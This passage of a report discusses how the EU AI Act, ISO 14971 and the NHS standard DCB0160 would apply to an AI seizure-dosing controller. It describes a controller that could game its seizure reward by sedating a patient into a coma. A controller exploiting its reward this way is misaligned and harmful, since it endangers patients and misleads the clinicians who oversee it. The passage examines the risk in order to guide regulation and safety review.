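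The general duties may still cover the problem. The EU Act requires providers to consider known and reasonably foreseeable risks, and anyone who works through the seizure reward on paper can foresee the coma. A shortcut that emerges only from thousands of training runs is harder to call foreseeable. The Act also requires that human overseers be able to override a system and stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, but this awareness may not help when the system's advice seems to be working.

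To control risk, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to consider a safer design first, then protective measures, and then warnings and training. For the seizure controller, this means considering removing its authority to sedate deeply first, then capping the dose, and then displaying a message on the screen. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that the standard works well for conventional devices but does not fully capture risks that arise from the interaction between clinicians and AI.

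The EU duties are not yet in force for these systems. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, which would normally include a dosing controller regulated as a medical device.

Even without a rule that specifically covers the controller's objective, an NHS trust preparing its safety case under DCB0160 could ask the manufacturer for the exact reward, the limits on the controller's commands and the results of any search for harmful policies that score well. If the manufacturer refused to disclose the reward, the trust could record that in its hazard log as a risk it could not assess.
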